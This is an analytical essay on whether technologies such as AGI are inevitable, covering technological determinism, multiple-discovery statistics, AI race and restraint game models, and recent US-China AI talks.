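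Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence for the sequence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology rarely leaps ahead; for example, nobody was trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. And scientists seem able to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. He called this evidence suggestive but not proof.

The evidence is also mostly about the order of inventions, and a fixed order doesn't make each step inevitable. A builder has to finish the second floor of a house before starting the third, but may stop at the second. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop productive technology, and he knew that this desire could determine whether they did. Manufacturers in France, and then independently in England, introduced interchangeable parts, but the system didn't become established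 in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

Heilbroner was more cautious about the effects of technology. A steam-powered factory needs workers who turn up at one place at fixed hours, and managers to supervise them, whoever owns it. But the Soviet Union had much the same factories as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist. Marx had written that the steam mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner concluded that "industrial manager" would have been closer to the truth. He recommended a "soft determinism", in which machines and society shape each other.

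In 1994 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three "faces" of technological determinism, which StudySmart's *Other thoughts on Technological Determinism* summarises. In normative accounts, a society replaces its political and ethical standards with efficiency and productivity. In nomological accounts, technology influences society through laws of nature, whatever people's standards are. The third kind concerns unintended consequences. Bimber thought that only nomological accounts deserved to be called determinism. Only they would support a claim of inevitability, because people who have let efficiency override their other values could change their minds, and an effect that nobody intended may still have been easy to avoid.

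Allan Dafoe published his own typology in 2015. In February 2025, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he described its main varieties to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Some theories concern the use of design for political ends. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Other theories concern momentum, as when a country that has spread its cities out for cars cannot easily create a dense centre for pedestrians. Dafoe also includes unintended consequences, and large patterns such as the steady growth in civilisations' energy use over centuries.

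Dafoe observed that scholars who study inventions close up tend to find people making choices, while those who look at centuries tend to find patterns that no one chose. Both can be right. In his analogy, one group of scientists explains waves by the wind, another explains them by thrown stones, and a third notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The first two would be wrong to dismiss the third just because nobody could yet say how the moon moved the sea. Dafoe attributes the large patterns to military and economic competition.

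### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture is about capabilities, so it does not predict their effects or any particular machine. People could, for example, have gained the capability of flight through a device that looked nothing like an aeroplane.

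The reasoning behind it is that funding may speed up one capability and neglect another, but the neglected one becomes easier to develop as instruments and knowledge improve. Eventually someone finds an indirect route to it, or the direct route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom compares long-range prediction to predicting a traveller's progress. We may have no idea where she will be after one hour but still be confident that she will have arrived after five.

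Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop, however much effort went into it. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even if research in general continued. The second possibility is the one that matters to anyone who hopes to prevent AGI, and the conjecture rules it out by assumption. Bostrom accepts that someone might find the conjecture plausible and still look for exceptions.

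Even if the claim is true, it establishes less than people may suppose. It gives no date, and it does not imply that anyone will use a capability once they have it. It also allows for a rerun of history in which the Industrial Revolution happened elsewhere, or in which inventions came only slowly. And research might effectively cease before the list was complete.

Bostrom also defines technology broadly enough to include institutions. If a reliable way for the whole world to restrain a dangerous technology is possible and counts as an important basic capability, the conjecture implies that people will obtain that too. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection to extreme determinism. He grants that humanity is not currently a well-coordinated agent, but thinks it has been moving in that direction, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could choose its path through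 the possible technologies. The conjecture does not cover the order in which capabilities are obtained, so it does not predict whether humanity would acquire this one before AGI.

### The argument from convergence

Barnett and colleagues go further than Bostrom. In an essay for Mechanize, they argue from four kinds of evidence that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose now.

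People who argue that inventions come when their time comes begin with inventors who arrived at the same invention independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for making aluminium without knowing of each other's work. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones.

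Societies that had no contact with each other have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas, a concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, hereditary nobles and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem societies face. They find the same pattern in biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) separately evolved eyes with a cornea, a lens, an iris and a retina.

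Their last piece of evidence is GPT-4. They estimate from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If technologies appear this soon after they become possible, inventors' decisions would seem to change when they appear by only a few years.

Dafoe made a similar point about AI in general to 80,000 Hours. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before those ideas had much impact, because computing was too expensive. If they had missed the ideas, he thinks, someone would have found them once any doctoral student could afford the experiments. So a breakthrough can't come much before the computing power it needs, and is unlikely to come much later.

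This is a plausible account of neural networks, but GPT-4 is a single case, and Barnett and colleagues chose it from among things that did get invented. The delay can be far longer. Dafoe himself mentions the seat belt, which could have been invented without cars but became common only decades after they did. The delay can also look short in hindsight if we count as a prerequisite everything that was missing until just before the invention, including the money and the motive, because every invention then follows quickly on its prerequisites.

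### Counting multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Their examples included calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such "multiples", which he had examined with Elinor Barber. Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and as many as nine in a few.

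Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's conclusion that multiples are "in principle the dominant pattern" and that discoveries made only once need special explanation. The words "in principle" matter because Merton was arguing that many discoveries with one discoverer would have had several if the others had not stopped work on learning that someone had beaten them to it. He did not find that most recorded discoveries were multiples.

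In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that pure chance can produce very similar counts, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that discoveries are bound to happen. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree that holds a thousand apples. Some men get an apple to themselves, others reach for one that someone else is already holding, and many apples are left untouched. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this idea from the late 1970s and tested it on other lists of multiples.

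The mathematics is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when there are many independent opportunities for it and each has a small chance. If μ is the average number of times that people make each possible discovery in a given period, the probability that exactly k people make a particular one is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, the probability that nobody makes the discovery is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. The probability that exactly one person makes it is also 37 per cent, which leaves 26 per cent for two or more. With 1,000 possible discoveries, the model would give 264 multiples, which happens to be the number Merton had.

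| Independent discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries (μ = 1) | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The model fits Merton's counts well except in the last row, where he found far more cases than it predicts. So even if more than a third of possible discoveries were never made, the list of multiples could be nearly the same as Merton's.

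The surplus in the last row suggests that some discoveries are much easier than others, which means that more of them are missed. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.8 discoverers and the other half an average of 0.2, keeping the overall average at 1. Multiples then rise slightly, to 28 per cent, but the share that nobody makes rises from 37 to 49 per cent. Frequent multiples among easy discoveries are therefore very weak evidence about hard ones.

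However, the counts do not prove that the misses exist. If every possible discovery were certain to have at least one discoverer, and the number of extra discoverers followed a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.7, the results would be almost the same. Scaled to the same total of 264 multiples, this gives 182 with two discoverers, 64 with three, 15 with four and 3 with five. The two assumptions lead to different results only in the rows for which Merton had no figures, so we cannot tell from his evidence which is correct.

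### The inventions that nobody made

Historians know about inventions like the telephone but cannot list the machines that nobody thought of. They can recognize a missed invention only if someone makes it later and it becomes clear that people could have had it earlier, as with the seat belt.

This also makes multiples look more common than they are. In Price's version of the model, multiples are 26 per cent of possible discoveries but 42 per cent of those made, because the record leaves out discoveries that nobody made. For multiples to be half of the discoveries made, μ would have to be about 1.26. Even then, 28 per cent of possible discoveries would remain unmade within the period.

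Merton's point about abandoned work supports the opposite conclusion. Publishing a discovery discourages rivals who would have succeeded a year later, and the count leaves them out. The average number of people who would have made each discovery without hearing of it must therefore be higher than the record suggests, and the share of possible discoveries that everyone would have missed must be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

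A longer period also strengthens the determinist's case. If people keep trying at the same rate, μ grows in proportion to the time. With an average of 1 per period, the share of discoveries that nobody has made falls from 37 per cent after one period to 14 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after five. This part of the model fits Bostrom's conjecture. But if half of the discoveries are hard, with the averages of 1.8 and 0.2 used above, about 18 per cent of the total are still unmade after five periods. A discovery with an average of zero, because it is impossible or because nobody tries, is never made.

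All these calculations treat the inventors as independent, but they seldom are. Hall and Héroult had never heard of each other, but they had learned the same chemistry and could both generate electricity on a scale that earlier chemists could not. Their simultaneous discovery shows that the aluminium process did not depend on either man, but not that a world without that chemistry would have found it.

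The same caution applies to AI. Suppose enough groups are working on AGI that, on average, five would succeed within some period. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them fail is under 1 per cent. But if they all rely on the same approach, and there is a 20 per cent chance that this approach cannot produce AGI, the probability that all of them fail is at least 20 per cent, however many groups there are.

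### Wheels, llamas and concrete

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to Barnett and colleagues with examples of technologies that failed to arrive on time. (The title compares their view to the Calvinist doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved.) Barnett and colleagues include the wheel in their list of inventions that separate civilisations reached on their own. Mesoamerican peoples made wheeled toys, but they used no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long.

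Drago disputes the common explanation that Mesoamerica had no suitable animals to pull a cart. He says that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas, farther south, had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a geared machine in the second century BC to track the heavens, and that nothing as complex appeared again until the fourteenth century AD. People also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

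His examples show that people can invent something without putting it to work, as Mesoamericans did with the wheel, and can lose a technology they once had, as happened with concrete. Neither example shows that the original invention was unlikely, but both count against the idea that every society must adopt the same efficient solution at a certain stage. Barnett and colleagues need that idea to argue that once a technology exists, it will replace workers.

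The Aztec comparison is also weak because Barnett and colleagues list similarities without counting differences. Spain had ocean-going ships, iron and gunpowder, which the Aztecs lacked. A fair test would fix a list of technologies in advance and count how many each society had. Few societies could serve as independent tests, though, because most civilisations of Europe, Asia and North Africa were in contact and ideas may have spread between them.

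Other critics emphasise pivotal individuals. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and a nuclear war had followed, there might be no AI industry today. This is a good argument against the view that the future is fixed unconditionally, but not against Bostrom's conjecture, which already sets aside catastrophes that end research. It also does not help people who would like to stop AI without a catastrophe.

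Drago also describes choices that sped up AI. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret, OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return, and most people inside OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He believes decisions like these brought general intelligence decades closer. That is hard to establish, and Dafoe's point about the falling cost of computing suggests a smaller effect. But if Drago is even partly right, a few organisations had a large influence over when general intelligence arrives.

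The determinist's best reply is the weaker claim that convergence may hold only for broad kinds of technology, such as writing, metalworking or calculating machines, and only over long periods. Mesoamericans had no carts in 1519, for example, but cars are common in Mexico City today. Barnett and colleagues qualify their own claim with "roughly" and allow that people can delay a technology.

Drago objects that the claim then becomes unfalsifiable, like any claim of inevitability without a date. He also notes that Mexico's cars came from elsewhere, and that the spread of an invention is different from its independent discovery. He thinks the narrower claim that only technologies with a decisive advantage are unstoppable is unfalsifiable too. If the only evidence that a technology lacked a decisive advantage is that people did without it, nothing could refute the claim.

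A determinist could answer by naming the capability and the date in advance, but the record of separate civilisations suggests that she would have to predict a wide range of dates. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia before 3000 BC and in Mesoamerica roughly two thousand or more years later. If the timing of AGI varied as much, two worlds could both be certain to develop it and still do so many centuries apart.

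### Replaying evolution

Biologists have had the same argument about the history of life. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould wrote that if we could rewind the tape of life to the distant past and play it again, he thought the result would be quite different each time, and nothing like human beings would probably reappear. His evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old. It contains many strange body plans, most of which died out, and Gould could see no sign that the survivors had been better designed.

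Simon Conway Morris, one of the palaeontologists whose work on those fossils Gould had celebrated, drew the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of cases in which separate lineages had evolved the same feature. He argued that the problems living things face have few good solutions, so evolution keeps arriving at the same ones, and that once life had begun, something like human intelligence was almost bound to appear. But he thought life might be so improbable that it had begun nowhere else.

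The camera-type eye supports Conway Morris, with some qualifications. Vertebrates and cephalopods inherited some of the same genes for building eyes from a common ancestor, much as Hall and Héroult started from the same chemistry. Their eyes also differ in that the nerve fibres run in front of the retina in vertebrates, leaving a blind spot, and behind it in octopuses. Drago objects that spiders have eight eyes and people have two, but both have eyes, so his example supports convergence on eyes in general and counts against it only in their details.

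Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and let them evolve in identical conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster than their ancestor, as Conway Morris would expect. But after more than 30,000 generations only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had surrounded all of them from the beginning. When the researchers restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability reappeared in only a few replays, all of them begun from later samples. It seems to have depended on earlier mutations that were of no obvious help in feeding on citrate when they arose.

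Whether evolution repeats itself depends on the trait. Eyes have evolved many times, but an intelligence that builds telescopes has evolved only once on Earth, as far as anyone knows. It isn't obvious which of these AGI resembles. Inventors can plan, as Chalmers points out, and can copy one another's successes. That makes convergence on a goal more likely once people have adopted it, but the comparison with eyes doesn't show whether they will adopt it.

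### Would another science have found the same things?

The philosopher Ian Hacking asked a similar question about scientific results in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). An inevitabilist, in his terms, thinks any successful physics would have ended up equivalent to ours. A contingentist thinks physicists could have built an equally successful physics that was not equivalent to ours in any sense. Hacking took the contingentist case from Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science who had argued that physics could have flourished without quarks.

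Hacking took a middle position. He thought that once scientists have asked a definite question and have the means to investigate it, the answer is not up to them, but that a different history might have led them to ask different questions. This fits the earlier point that a correct result may be inevitable given a proper investigation, even though the investigation itself was not inevitable.

AGI fits this picture awkwardly because people would make it rather than discover it. Still, something like Hacking's division applies. A given design with a given amount of computing power either would or would not produce a machine that reasons as well as a person, and people on any path who tried it would get the same result. But whether anyone tries it depends on what they want and can pay for. Heilbroner similarly wrote that the general level of technology may follow its own path, while its areas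 of application reflect the rewards a society offers.

### Laws and trends

Determinists often support their view with long, smooth curves. Dafoe mentions Moore's law, the regular exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which for decades let people predict computing power years in advance. He also mentions the economies of Germany and Japan, which returned to their pre-war paths within about ten years of the Second World War. People naturally feel that something must be driving such patterns and will continue to drive them.

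The philosopher Karl Popper warned against mistaking trends for laws in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a change in one direction at particular times and places. A trend may have an explanation, but it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and Popper noted that a trend that has persisted for centuries can change within a decade. He accused believers in historical destiny of being unable to imagine that those conditions might change. Moore's law is a trend in this sense, because it depended on companies that kept paying for ever more expensive factories and on transistors that could still shrink.

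Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. This rules out detailed forecasts of scientific ideas. It is a weaker objection to Heilbroner's modest claim that scientists can foresee roughly what technology will be able to do. Someone may reasonably expect cheaper batteries without knowing the chemistry that will make them cheaper.

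A trend is more informative when we know what conditions it depends on, and Heilbroner named them for technological determinism. He thought machines had become a major force in history only since about 1700, and only in the West, because markets had begun to reward new techniques and spread them automatically, science then provided a steady supply of ideas, and the agencies that might have guided the process were still rudimentary. Writing in 1967, he expected technological change to keep feeling imposed from outside until the public had far more control over it.

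## Does competition force someone to build it?

Markets reward a new technique whether or not anyone wants its consequences, because a manufacturer who refuses a better machine loses customers to one who buys it. Many people make the same argument about AI, where countries compete as well as companies. On this view, superintelligence can arrive without anyone wanting it, because those who build powerful AI gain wealth and military strength while others fall behind, until the builders make all the important decisions.

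### Selection by rivalry

Dafoe calls his version of this argument military-economic adaptationism. Societies differ in their tools and institutions for many reasons, and some of these differences make a society richer or better at war. Such a society can conquer its neighbours, outgrow them or frighten them into copying it. Over time, the tools and institutions that remain are mostly those that help a society compete. On this view, technology therefore follows a fairly fixed path, even though each society makes its own choices.

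His example is Japan, whose rulers had kept out most foreigners for more than two hundred years before American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade. A new government took power in 1868, and within a few decades it had built railways, factories and a modern army. Japan could do without Western technology only as long as no stronger power came near.

Foreign pressure doesn't always have this effect. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) look to elite beliefs for part of the reason Japan modernised its state while Qing China failed to. A believer in selection can accept this, since China later lost a war to Japan in 1895. The theory predicts which kind of society will prevail, and it can be right even if many societies fail to adapt.

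A related, older idea appears in Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, which made economic and military rivalry between societies part of a Marxist theory of history. The military historian Alex Roland takes the opposite view. He says that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it, an image Jedlička (2026) discusses in *Why do we need social singularity?*. People choose once when they invent something and again when they adopt it. Dafoe's mechanism leaves both choices open, but if one country goes ahead, holding back puts the others at a greater disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on the circumstances, and a state with no serious rival can ignore a technology for a long time.

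Selection also favours technologies that benefit their owners, but people who fear superintelligence think it would destroy its owners along with everyone else. Societies can learn from one that a technology has ruined, but only if it hasn't ruined them too. Competition could still push people towards a technology that would ruin everyone, because it might benefit its owners greatly in the years before the disaster.

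Evolutionary arguments work best when there are many competitors over long periods. Only a few firms and two countries are now close to building the most powerful AI, and two governments can negotiate in a way that species cannot. A model of strategy is therefore more informative in this case than an evolutionary one.

### A race that someone always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

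Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that every team has safety s and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

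s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5, but neither will, because each could then do better by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

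| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. Surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay in front. The danger falls as μ rises, because skill then decides the race and teams gain little from recklessness. However, if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, since the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

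When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader were any more careful than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. This result bears on American export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they already have a substantial lead in computing power, which they should not squander. In the model a longer lead does let the leader be more careful. But if the controls also make the two sides more hostile, they can do more harm than good. A lead of 0.4 with enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.6 with enmity of 1 gives only 0.6. (Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back.)

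Armstrong and colleagues assume a race to AI and calculate how dangerous it would be. Their model is often cited as if it showed that such a race is unavoidable, but it can't show that because it gives no team the option of staying out. They also mention that teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium.

### A game in which both can hold back

In a simpler game that adds the missing option, two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. Whenever either country builds, both also lose L, the expected loss from a disaster. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

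| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −L, 4 − L |
| A builds | 4 − L, −L | 1 − L, 1 − L |

If L is zero, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Country A does better by building whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither built.

Once L exceeds 1, building alone is worth less than 3, so a country that expects the other to hold back should hold back too. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, but mutual building still is too, however large L is, because a country that expects the other to build will suffer the loss anyway and might as well get the extra 1. Two governments that both consider superintelligence disastrous could therefore both build it, each because it expected the other to.

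How much trust do they need? Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability q. Holding back gives A an expected payoff of 3q − (1 − q)L, and building gives it 3q + 1 − L. Holding back is better when

q × L > 1, or q > 1/L

If L is 1.25, A will hold off only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will too. The threshold falls to 50 per cent if L is 2, and to 10 per cent if L is 10. The two countries may also disagree about L. If A puts it at 3 and B puts it at 0.5, B will build whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will build too.

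A country that dreads a rival's victory needs more trust before it will hold back. If the country left behind gets −3 instead of 0, before subtracting L, then at L = 2 it has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other side will hold back, up from 50 per cent. Enmity has the same effect in the race model.

The game so far assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one, but Armstrong and colleagues argue that racing can make each builder more careless. Suppose the expected loss is therefore 2 if one country builds and 4 if both do. With the original payoffs, a country facing a builder gets −2 by holding back and −3 by joining in. Each country now does better to hold back whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to race. "They will build it anyway" is therefore a good reason to build only if the advantage of joining the race outweighs the danger it adds.

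Verification can also help countries that see no danger. Let d be the probability that each would detect the other's building in time to start building as well. A country that breaks the agreement then has an expected payoff of 4 − 3d − L, so at L = 0 cheating is worse than complying if d is above one third. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff from building alone. If that were 100 instead of 4, detection would have to work about 98 per cent of the time. People who think that the first superintelligence would give its owner control of the world, and who don't think it would escape its owner's control, are right to find ordinary inspections inadequate.

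### The case that so few can agree

The game has two players, which is realistic only if two governments can decide for everyone able to build superintelligence. With more players, one country's restraint prevents the disaster only if all the others hold back too. If each does so independently with probability q, the condition for N players becomes q^(N−1) > 1/L. At L = 2, q must exceed 50 per cent for a country with one rival and about 93 per cent for a country with ten.

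The strongest evidence that an agreement is feasible is that so few places can build frontier AI. Borretti points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, and that even North Korea now has them, whereas only America and China are racing to build superintelligence. He adds that the leading researchers keep moving between the same few companies and use the same methods. He counts two frontier companies, which may be too low, since LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, counted at least four in the United States at the beginning of 2025. But governments can regulate the companies on their own territory, so four companies in one country still count as one party to an agreement.

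Borretti also has an answer to the prisoner's dilemma. If Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, he argues, so can the Chinese, and neither side has an interest in destroying itself. In the game's terms, L is large for both. That would make restraint an equilibrium, but to reach it each side must also believe that the other has understood the danger. Many informed people in both countries think the danger is small.

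His case is stronger because frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could in principle count, and the United States already controls who may buy many of them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. The US government has reasons to exaggerate the effect of its controls, but a country that depends on another's chips has less scope to cheat on an agreement. China's dependence may not last, since Bessent also said it was ordering few H200s, the best American chips it is allowed to buy, as it tried to develop its own.

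### The case that diffusion will undo it

However, AI capabilities have so far spread quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which LawAI describes as matching recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, first released about four months earlier. Because r1 is an open-weight model, anybody can download and run it, and no later agreement could recall it. By September 2026 Chinese models were often cheaper to use than advanced American ones and by some measures just as capable, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). They may still be well behind on other measures, but a lag of months would give an agreement little protection.

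Falling costs make the problem worse. Amodei told Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's low prices continued an existing trend. Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of AI halves every year. A system that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in ten years, and thousands of organisations could afford it. Each would then have to be almost 100 per cent reliable.

Both arguments depend on how followers catch up. Three American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from Claude and GPT by "distillation", which means training one model on the output of another. As KPBS reports, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If distillation accounts for much of the catching up, capabilities spread fast only while someone is advancing the frontier, because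 nobody can distil a superintelligence that doesn't exist. A pause by the leaders would let the followers draw level, but after that they would have to fund the research for further advances themselves.

So diffusion is a weaker objection to an agreement made before superintelligence exists than to one made afterwards, but it still applies. Cheaper chips and better methods would keep lowering the cost of the next step towards superintelligence, and inspectors would have to watch more and smaller data centres every year. Two governments might manage this for a decade, but to keep it up for fifty years they would probably have to bring in most other countries and control the supply of chips much more tightly.

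### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials welcomed the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. On the race model, such insight can do harm as well as good, because knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Knowing whether the rival is keeping a promise, however, helps both sides.

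In January Amodei wrote that he saw no way to get authoritarian countries to stop. In September he called for a global slowdown, which he said would "require cooperation with China", but he also asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips. Making both requests antagonized China, although many people would see no contradiction between them, since a country can bargain from a position of strength. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, in the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

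The two governments nevertheless agreed later that month to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". This is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about machines that surpass humans. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said before the next summit that the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models.

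That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this would not affect the competition between the two countries. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on chips and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

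None of these agreements limits what either country may build. They may make restraint a little easier later, since governments that report accidents to each other have some practice exchanging sensitive information. But progress is slow even on more familiar dangers. The two militaries have been trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes part of the delay to disagreement within the American government.

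The leaders' statements also give some idea of how they see the game. Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", which suggests a small L, and his remark about winning suggests a large prize for building alone. If he believes both, he is in a prisoner's dilemma, and only very reliable verification would make restraint attractive. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with a larger L, but also with wanting controllable AI as soon as possible. Public statements are weak evidence of what either man believes, since a leader who feared AI might hide his fear as a bargaining tactic.

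The people who hold these beliefs could change their minds or be replaced. VOA also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If a future American government shared her view and China's government did not, the United States would be in the position of country A above, which fears the disaster but builds anyway because its rival will.

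## Have societies refused technologies they could have built?

The payoffs in a game of mutual restraint are invented, so we can't learn from them how people behave when a tempting and dangerous technology is within reach. History provides some evidence of this. Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies open to it, and that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

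An unbuilt technology is evidence of restraint only if someone could have built it, expected to gain from it and decided against it. One of Grace's examples fails this test. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although some 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. The delay supports her view that economic forces are weak, but it was a case of neglect rather than refusal. Other technologies are missing because few people wanted them, or because someone built them and lost money.

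Delay is harder to classify, because a society refuses something valuable but only for a time. Grace reports that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

As a candidate for president in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said that "because of new inventions" 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). In March 1963 he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and he could imagine 25 at some point in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). The actual number was five at the end of 1964 and probably seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb. Kristensen and Korda count nine today, with an estimated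 12,187 warheads (*World nuclear forces*, 2026).

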